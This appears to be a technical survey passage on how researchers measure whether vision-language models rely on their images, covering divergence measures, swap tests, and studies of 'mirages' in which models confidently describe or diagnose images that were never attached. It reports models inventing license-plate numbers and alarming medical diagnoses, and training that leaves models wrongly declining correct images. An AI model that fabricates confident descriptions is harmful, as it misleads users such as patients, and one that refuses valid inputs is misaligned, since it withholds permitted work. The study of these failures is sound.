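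Removing an image can also make a model fail to answer in the required form. One model in the study gave unusable answers to 54 of 144 gray images but only one of 144 real frames. Its usable choices did not change. If a model never refuses with an image, refuses 37.5% of the time without one, and otherwise answers as before, the divergence is log2 (1 / 0.625) = 0.68 bits. Comparing only the usable answers removes this effect, although some people may count a refusal as a meaningful response to a missing image.

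When a researcher sees only a model's answers, not its probabilities, a changed answer may reflect random variation rather than the removal of the input. Kimi-K3 changed its choice for 77% of frames when a gray image replaced the real one, but it also changed its choice 79% of the time when it received the identical frame twice. De Curtò and colleagues therefore use a repeat of the same input as a baseline for random variation.

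A model's output for a black image is not necessarily a neutral prior. *Seeing without Looking* (2026), a study of vision-language benchmarks, uses a black image as its "no image" condition because some models require an image. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), a model had to judge whether a picture supported a sentence. When the picture was black, the model's accuracy fell to chance, but it answered "supports" unusually often and sometimes described nonexistent scenes to justify that answer.

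Even a large effect from a blank image can be hard to interpret. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested models on tasks that involve cooperation with another agent. A blank image raised one model's score for directional signals from 0.04 to 0.56. The paper suggests that visual detail distracted the model from signaling. The blank image itself may also have encouraged signaling, and comparing the two conditions cannot separate these explanations.

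Noise avoids some of the difficulties of a plain surface. *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026) replaces each photograph with random pixels that have the same average and spread in each color channel. This removes recognizable objects but keeps the image's size and the number and positions of its tokens. The paper does not assume that the replacement removes every visual signal. The noise for a photograph of a lawn would still be greener on average than the noise for a photograph of snow, so the removal is also incomplete by Covert and colleagues' definition.

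### From a masked image to an average

PGPO, the training method of Ye and colleagues, computes its comparison output with the image masked, although the formula behind it uses the output averaged over images. Ye and colleagues use the same symbol for both outputs and give no reason why the two should be equal.

The reward does not depend directly on the accuracy of the masked output, so training does not specifically push that output closer to the average. The mismatch between the two could even grow during training and look like a growing dependence on the image.

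The correct average is also harder to compute for a word in the middle of a response than for a single answer. The words already written are part of the retained context, and they make some images more likely than others. Each candidate image needs a weight proportional to

p(x | question) × the probability of the words so far, given x and the question

For example, suppose a photograph is equally likely to show a white cat or a black dog. The model names the right animal with probability 0.9, and then always names the color in the photograph. After it writes "cat", the cat photograph has a weight of 0.9 and the dog photograph 0.1. The average output for the next word is therefore 0.9 for "white" and 0.1 for "black".

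With the cat photograph, the divergence for the color is 0.152 bits after "cat" and 3.322 bits after "dog", or 0.469 bits on average. Adding the 0.531 bits for the animal gives exactly 1 bit, the amount needed to identify one of two equally likely photographs. Keeping the weights at one half each would give 1 bit for the color and 1.531 bits in total, more than the choice of photograph could provide.

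The result also depends on which images are included in the average. If each question in a dataset comes with only one diagram, the average over diagrams that occur with that question is P_x, so the divergence from it is zero. To get a useful answer, the researcher has to specify a wider collection, such as diagrams of triangles with different side lengths, and the number of bits will depend on that choice.

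A researcher could check PGPO's masked output by running the model with a sample of suitable images, averaging the outputs with the weights described above, and comparing the result with the masked output. This would require an extra run for every image in the sample. PGPO can be useful in training without this check, but the check is necessary to support the claim about exact bits.

### Comparing with an average from the start

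Some researchers avoid the problem by never removing the input. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, use CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a caption match. Its training rewards it for picking the true caption of an image from a batch that also contains the captions of other images. In the ideal case, a matching score s satisfies

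p(caption | image) / p(caption) = exp(s) / Z

where Z depends only on the image. The denominator on the left is the caption's probability over the whole collection. The divergence computed from this ratio is therefore a specific surprise, with the average already built in. The same method works in the other direction, and measures how much a caption changes the distribution over images.

Uchiyama and colleagues applied it to photographs and captions from MSCOCO. Captions with unusual content scored highest, including several about a street sign for "Bodacious Drive". All of the top 12 had exactly the same score, 8.5172 nats. This is the natural logarithm of 5,000, which suggests that each of them singled out one image in a sample of 5,000. The score would probably have been higher with a larger sample. (The formula as printed has an extra factor in one term and would not give this ceiling,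 so the scores presumably come from the correct version.)

The lowest scores went to captions such as "There is no image here to provide a caption for", which people had written when they had no picture to describe. Even the lowest score was 1.74 nats, or 2.5 bits, so a caption saying that the image is missing still changes this model's distribution over images and is not equivalent to having no caption.

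The approach depends on how well the model has learned the ratio. In tests on artificial data with known ratios, CLIP's training method recovered them almost perfectly. The training method of SigLIP, a related model, sometimes did well but in one setting explained only 9% of the variation in the ratios. Uchiyama and colleagues also have to assume that the collection of interest resembles the training data.

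In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much information single words give a language model by comparing the output for each word with the average output over 800 words. They put each word into 150 questions, such as one about the gender of the person or thing named, and compared the probabilities of the permitted answers separately for each question. They thought a blank input would be simpler, but chose the average because it corrects better for biases in the outputs, such as those due to answer length. Words with specific meanings, such as the names of famous people, generally scored higher than common words.

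Cho and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so these scores are not terms of the mutual information. The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. For outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 against an average of 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0.147 bits, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the average is 0.531 bits. It is also symmetric, and because it cannot exceed 1 bit, extreme cases do not dominate the results.

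Their average also reflects the word list rather than ordinary English. The list has about 50 words in each of 16 categories, so a rare adjective such as "eldritch" counts as much as "in". Weighting the words by frequency would bring the average closer to the outputs for common words and would probably lower those words' scores further.

A divergence of zero means something different when the output is compared with an average output instead of the output without the input. In a thought experiment supporting their measure, Cho and colleagues argue that a word that never appeared in training would have almost no effect on the model and should therefore carry almost no information. But a word with no effect leaves the output as it would be without the word, which may be far from the average. In the first example of this section, suppose a very rare photograph has no effect on the model, so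 the output stays at 0.99 and 0.01, as for the blank image. Its divergence from the blank-image output is zero, but its divergence from the average output of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.92 bits. Although the photograph has no effect compared with a blank image, someone who knows that the model received it can predict the answer much better than someone who doesn't.

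## Whether a large or small divergence is evidence of understanding

Researchers who agree on how to remove a photograph can still disagree about what the size of the divergence shows. Experiments published in 2026 give reasons to doubt that a small divergence proves the model ignored the photograph, or that a large one proves the model understood it.

### Descriptions of missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images that were not attached, in 20 categories from chest X-rays to license plates. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the most capable at the end of 2025. Asadi and colleagues define a mirage as a model's description of a nonexistent image without any sign of doubt. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave a number for a Texas license plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When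 asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each described features that supported its answer.

The models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt also told them to rely on the visual evidence, as prompts in such tests often do, most did so 90–100% of the time. The rate depends heavily on the set-up. According to CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, a Carnegie Mellon student found that models invented a diagnosis for a missing medical image only 18% of the time.

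Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, falsely stating in the prompt that an image was attached. The model diagnosed diseases more often than it reported normal findings, and its most common diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis that was not based on any image.

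These results concern what models do without an image. A model that describes a cat when given no photograph may still base its answers closely on a photograph when it has one.

### How much accuracy survives without images

A second experiment compared four models' accuracy with and without images on six benchmarks. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks and was highest for medical ones.

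These percentages include lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 80% of the time with images and guesses at random without them keeps 62.5% of its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues also state that accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy images added, but some of their counts do not fit this. On MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 questions correctly without images, or 32%. With images it scored 69%, so the images added 37 points. The 32% and 69% figures may come from separate runs.

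In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) checked the effect of guessing by giving five models 4,751 questions without the images. On 46% of the questions, at least one model was right. That share was 61% for multiple-choice questions, but it would have been 70% if all five models had chosen at random. It was 17.5% for open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely. The images raised average accuracy by 1 point on a set of expert medical questions and by 77 points on questions about scanned documents. How much accuracy remains without the images therefore depends a great deal on the questions.

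The same problem affects a method that Asadi and colleagues propose for cleaning benchmarks. They delete every question that at least one of the models being compared answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. Random guessing by three models would alone remove 49% of five-option questions. After MicroVQA was cleaned, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. The cleaning probably keeps many questions whose wording points to a wrong answer.

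Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed all the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since the model never receives an image, no image can change its output, and the divergence is always zero. This shows that the model's accuracy, though not due to luck, does not come from examining the X-rays. The accuracy score alone would not show this.

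In another test, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy on all three benchmarks was lower than when they asked the same questions without mentioning the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level problems, accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in five and unchanged in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that behaves as if an image were present uses patterns in the benchmark that it does not use when told to guess. The new prompt also asked for a reason, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of telling the model that the image is missing. But it does show that a model's output without the image can vary with the prompt, so a researcher who measures the divergence has to decide whether to tell the model that the image is missing.

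### A photograph that confirms what the model expected

Asadi and colleagues suggest detecting mirages by comparing a model's answers with and without images. They write that systems whose outputs do not meaningfully shift "are, by definition, not grounding their reasoning in that input".

This is too strong. Suppose the wording of a question leads a model to give "cat" a probability of 0.95 without a photograph. The photograph does show a cat, and the probability rises to 0.97. The divergence is

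0.97 × log2 (0.97 / 0.95) + 0.03 × log2 (0.03 / 0.05) = 0.007 bits

A model that ignored the photograph would give almost the same result. But if the first model instead receives a photograph of a dog and gives "dog" a probability of 0.97, the divergence is 4.0 bits. The model read both photographs, but the first showed what it already rated as likely. A small divergence is therefore strong evidence against reading only if the photograph should have changed the answer.

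The comparison also fails if it uses the distribution of answers to a whole type of question, which Asadi and colleagues may have meant, since their suggestion mentions "a given query type". Suppose half the photographs in a collection show cats and half show dogs, and a model always names the right animal when given the photograph. Without a photograph, it says "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time. The overall distribution of answers is then the same with and without photographs, although each photograph completely determines the answer. Comparing the two distributions measures only how much the average output with photographs differs from the output without one.

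If a model's output is the same without a photograph as with every photograph that could accompany a question, then photographs do not affect its answer to that question. Its answers to other questions might still show that it can read photographs.

### Why training tolerates a model that ignores images

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train vision-language models. A training example consists of an image V, a question Q and the correct answer A, and the penalty is the surprisal of the correct answer. The best possible model has an average penalty of H(A | Q, V). The best model that ignores images has an average penalty of H(A | Q). The difference is

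H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

A model that ignores images loses only the conditional mutual information between the answer and the image, given the question. If the photographs accompanying a question are clear, and 99% show cats and the rest show dogs, the loss is 0.081 bits per question. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, it would be 1 bit.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the training penalty cannot identify whether a model uses images, but this holds only if the mutual information is practically zero. At 0.081 bits, a model that uses the photographs still does better than one that ignores them, so training weakly favors using them. Ahmed and colleagues add that the language part of the model has usually had a lot of training already, which makes it easier for the model to rely on text.

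The same quantity explains why a model that always names the right animal can have a small average divergence. In this collection, such a model has an average output of 0.99 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog". Its output diverges from that average by 0.014 bits for a cat photograph and 6.64 bits for a dog photograph. The mean is only 0.081 bits because dog photographs are rare. A researcher who tested only cat photographs could easily conclude that the model was not using the photographs.

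Their second result concerns missing images. If every training example includes the right image, the penalty does not depend on what the model would do without one, so training never determines that response. This is a simplification, because developers also train these models on text without images. Ahmed and colleagues then suppose that a model given no image averages its outputs over the images likely to accompany the question. Such a model would usually produce a mirage, answering as if it had seen the most likely image. The averaging is an assumption, but it fits the finding about diagnoses if medical images in training data mostly show diseases.

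Without an image, such a model's output would equal its average output across images, as a proper prior must, at least for images like those in its training data. Producing mirages could therefore make the output without an image a better prior. If a model instead responds that no image was provided, its output is useless as a prior.

### Swapping one photograph for another

Ahmed and colleagues define a model's grounding by means of a swap test:

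G = average of D(P_x || P_x′)

Here x and x′ are two images drawn independently from those that could accompany the same question. G is zero only if the image never changes the distribution of answers.

In the following table, the collection has two equally likely photographs, one of a cat and one of a dog. Each model gives even odds when there is no photograph.

| Model | Output for the cat photograph (cat, dog) | Output for the dog photograph (cat, dog) | Divergence from no photograph (bits) | Swap measure G (bits) |
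|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors the right animal | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.27 |
| Gives the same answer to both | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Favors the wrong animal | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.27 |

The first model's two outputs diverge by 2.54 bits, as in the earlier example of an answer that flips. Two random draws give different photographs half the time, so the average divergence is 1.27 bits. The second model's average is zero, although removing the photograph changes its output as much as it changes the first model's.

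G is not an amount of information either. For the first model, it exceeds the mutual information of 0.53 bits because it also includes the average divergence in the opposite direction, from the average output to each photograph's output, which is 0.74 bits. This doesn't matter if the researcher only wants to know whether the answer depends on the image.

The third model gets the same score on the swap measure as the first but is usually wrong. A researcher therefore also has to check whether the model's answers are correct, which requires swaps with known correct answers.

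*Seeing without Looking* made such swaps by using an image generator to replace an object in a photograph, such as a baseball glove, with something unrelated. The correct answer to whether the object was present changed from "yes" to "no", but six open models still answered "yes" 27–63% of the time. A removal test would have correctly suggested that the models depended on their images, because deleting the whole image had reduced accuracy on the original benchmark to about chance. But the models apparently relied partly on the scene around the object. Some edited photographs could have contained a second object of the same kind, which would make "yes" correct.

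In the same experiments, blacking out the object often lowered the probability a model gave to "yes" without changing its answer. Someone who recorded only the answers, and not the probabilities, would miss this effect.

The effect of a swap can depend on when it happens. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, made 800 pairs of similar images that required different answers to the same question. They let a model reason about one image, replaced it with the other, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning, and had the model continue. Most models failed to detect the change. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, a large open model, was 88.8% accurate when it received the second image from the start and 34.1% accurate when the image changed partway through.

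The models could answer questions about both images separately, with accuracies that differed by at most 6.3 points. The same model reached 85.4% when the user sent a separate message asking it to look again, so the retained context has a large effect. After a model has described an image in words, its next words may depend more on the description than on the image. A small divergence at that point does not show that the model never read the image. The model may also write that it will check the image and then not do so.

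### Models that learn to decline

Ahmed and colleagues propose a training method called TIDE to reduce mirages. In the first stage, a model learns to match each question with the correct image out of five. In the second, it receives each question with four images: the correct one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind, such as another chest X-ray, and a wrong one of a different kind. It learns to answer for the correct image and to decline for the other three.

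They tried the method on ten open models, in 15 training runs. The mirage rate, which is the share of black or wrong images for which the model answered as if it had the right image, fell from 45.0–88.2% before training to 2.9–18.1% after. GPT-5.5 judged the responses using a caption of each image. It labeled more responses as mirages than human judges did, so the true rates are probably lower.

The table shows the averages for four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters.

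| Image and response | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black image, mirage | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| Wrong image of a different kind, mirage | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Wrong image of the same kind, mirage | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Correct image, wrongly declined | 2.6 | 14.8 |

The last row shows the rate of false refusals, a drawback of the method, which varied from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs. In one run with another model, InternVL3, the mirage rate fell to 2.9%, but the model declined to answer for 44.3% of the correct images and its accuracy dropped from 52.9% to 35.9%.

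Declining is the right response to a missing image, but it makes a large divergence almost automatic. Suppose a model declines with probability 0.99 when the image is blank, and gives "cat" and "dog" 0.005 each. For every real photograph it gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, whatever the photograph shows. The divergence is

0.9 × log2 (0.9 / 0.005) + 0.1 × log2 (0.1 / 0.005) = 7.17 bits

Before the model learned to decline, it might have given even odds for a blank image, and the divergence would have been 0.53 bits. The other 6.64 bits come only from its new response to blanks. A swap test would give zero both before and after this change.

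Ahmed and colleagues ran an experiment close to this case, in which they trained Qwen2.5-VL only on correct images and black ones. The model then produced no mirages for black images, but its mirage rate rose from 37.2% to 91.6% for wrong images of the same kind and from 24.6% to 91.6% for wrong images of a different kind. It had learned to tell a black image from a photograph, but it accepted almost any photograph as the one in the question.

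A model can also become more accurate while producing more mirages. Training only on correct images raised the model's accuracy from 49.0% to 56.2%, but its mirage rate rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. Reducing mirages does not guarantee that a model reads images better. After the full training, the model's accuracy on HallusionBench, a separate test of visual reasoning and illusions, rose from 56.2% to 56.7%, a difference well within sampling error.

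### Inputs that should make no difference

A large divergence does not show that the model found something relevant in its input if irrelevant text can also change the output. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before ordinary test questions. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks.

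Changes in opposite directions largely cancel out in this average. Zhang and colleagues therefore average the size of the change, ignoring its direction, and subtract the amount expected from random variation between runs. By this measure, GPT-5.5's chance of a correct answer changed by 1.4–4.9 points, depending on the benchmark. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller Google model, the change reached 13.6 points on a set of difficult science questions.

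A few questions accounted for most of the effect. Mistral Large 3's accuracy fell by 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the science questions. The affected questions differed between models, with almost no correlation. Answers were somewhat more likely to change when a model was uncertain, but uncertainty did not predict whether they would get better or worse.

Text can have a similar effect on answers to questions about images. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) added unrelated Wikipedia passages after such questions. Accuracy generally fell, and models became more likely to answer "no". The effects were stronger when the prompt presented the passage as possibly related to the image.

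Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, measured such an effect with the Kullback-Leibler divergence itself. They asked five open models to fill in a missing "he" or "she" in sentences about two people, such as a mechanic and a customer, without revealing the gender of the person the pronoun referred to. They then added an opening sentence that used a pronoun for the other person. Calling the customer "she" gives no information about the mechanic's gender, but the added sentence often changed the pronoun the models chose. In four of the five models, it caused a larger average divergence from the original output than an unrelated sentence with no pronoun did.

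Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the models were just repeating the first pronoun. In 19–52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, neither repetition nor any other separate shift in each answer could explain the full pattern. They did not test people, who might also be influenced by the first pronoun. The result shows that a divergence can come from a part of the input that is irrelevant to the question, but it does not show that the models understood nothing.

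### Looking inside the model

Some researchers have looked for signs of mirages in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. This could help when the answer does not show whether the model used the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on activations to separate mirage-like responses from others.

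To train the probes, they labeled a response to a real image mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and non-mirage-like if the model replied, without the image, that it needed one. To stop the probes from relying on the topic, they paired differently worded versions of the same question that received different labels.

On these pairs, linear probes were right 57–81% of the time, depending on the model, the benchmark and the part of the network. A classifier given only the text of the responses was right 45–67% of the time. The activations therefore contained some information about the label that this simple text classifier could not find.

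However, the labels depend on the assumption that an unchanged answer is a mirage. The model whose probability for "cat" moved from 0.95 to 0.97 would probably get a mirage-like label even though it used the photograph. The probes can be no more reliable than this assumption, and Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

Another type of probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and was right 71–97% of the time. This is less impressive than it looks because the labels also come from comparing the responses with and without the image, and the activations include those for the words of each response. A probe could therefore succeed largely by detecting that the model had declined to answer without the image.

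Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that does not exist. Their evidence is mainly that the probes worked best on a set of radiology questions that people could rarely answer without the image. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not test whether changing the activations would change the answers.

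*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, rather than the answering model's activations, to check how well the image fits the question, and withholds the answer if the fit is poor. Across 14 models, 57.3–75.0% of all responses were mirages without this check. The maximum possible was 75%, because three quarters of the images were blank or wrong. The check reduced the figure to 7.5%, so one in ten unsuitable images still passed. Wrong images of the same kind were the hardest to catch. The method can detect whether a model has a suitable image, but not whether the model used it.

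### What a better test would need

A better test would use several swaps, with the correct answer to each predicted in advance. Suppose a photograph shows three red blocks on the left and two blue blocks on the right, and the question is how many red blocks are on the left. The table compares a model that answers the question with two that use shortcuts. All three models decline to answer when there is no photograph.

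| Photograph | Counts red blocks on the left | Counts all blocks on the left | Counts red blocks anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| Original | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One left block painted blue | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| One right block painted red | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Both swaps are needed to distinguish these models, since removing the photograph does not. Painting a left block blue identifies the model that ignores color, and painting a right block red identifies the one that ignores position. The second swap should not change the answer, so a large divergence after it would be a sign of failure.

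*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) uses a similar design. One swap recolors objects so that the correct count changes, and another recolors an object elsewhere so that the count stays the same. A third replaces the model's stored representation of the image with one computed from the same image, to check that the replacement procedure has no effect. The model's text never changed in this control.

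The direction of the change matters as well as its size. If painting a left block blue moves the model's answer from 3 to 4, the divergence may be as large as if the answer had moved to 2. A researcher should record whether the probability of the new correct answer rises, and whether it becomes the most likely answer. Repeating the test with the same photograph shows how much of the change is random. The questions should require more than copying, since a model that reads out a number printed in the image would pass any test in which the swap changed that number.

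Finally, the test needs new cases, because a model can learn the test. A developer who trained a model on thousands of photographs of blocks, with the same two kinds of swap, might get perfect scores from a model that could not count anything else. Ahmed and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by leaving out one of their ten subject areas in each training run and testing the model on it. The average mirage rate on the omitted areas was 9.0%, compared with 8.5% after training on all ten. On MMStar, a benchmark they had not used in training, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy stayed about the same. So the tendency to decline transferred well. These results don't show whether a model's ability to count blocks transfers. A researcher could test that with cups on shelves or cars in a parking lot, and with kinds of changes not used in training.
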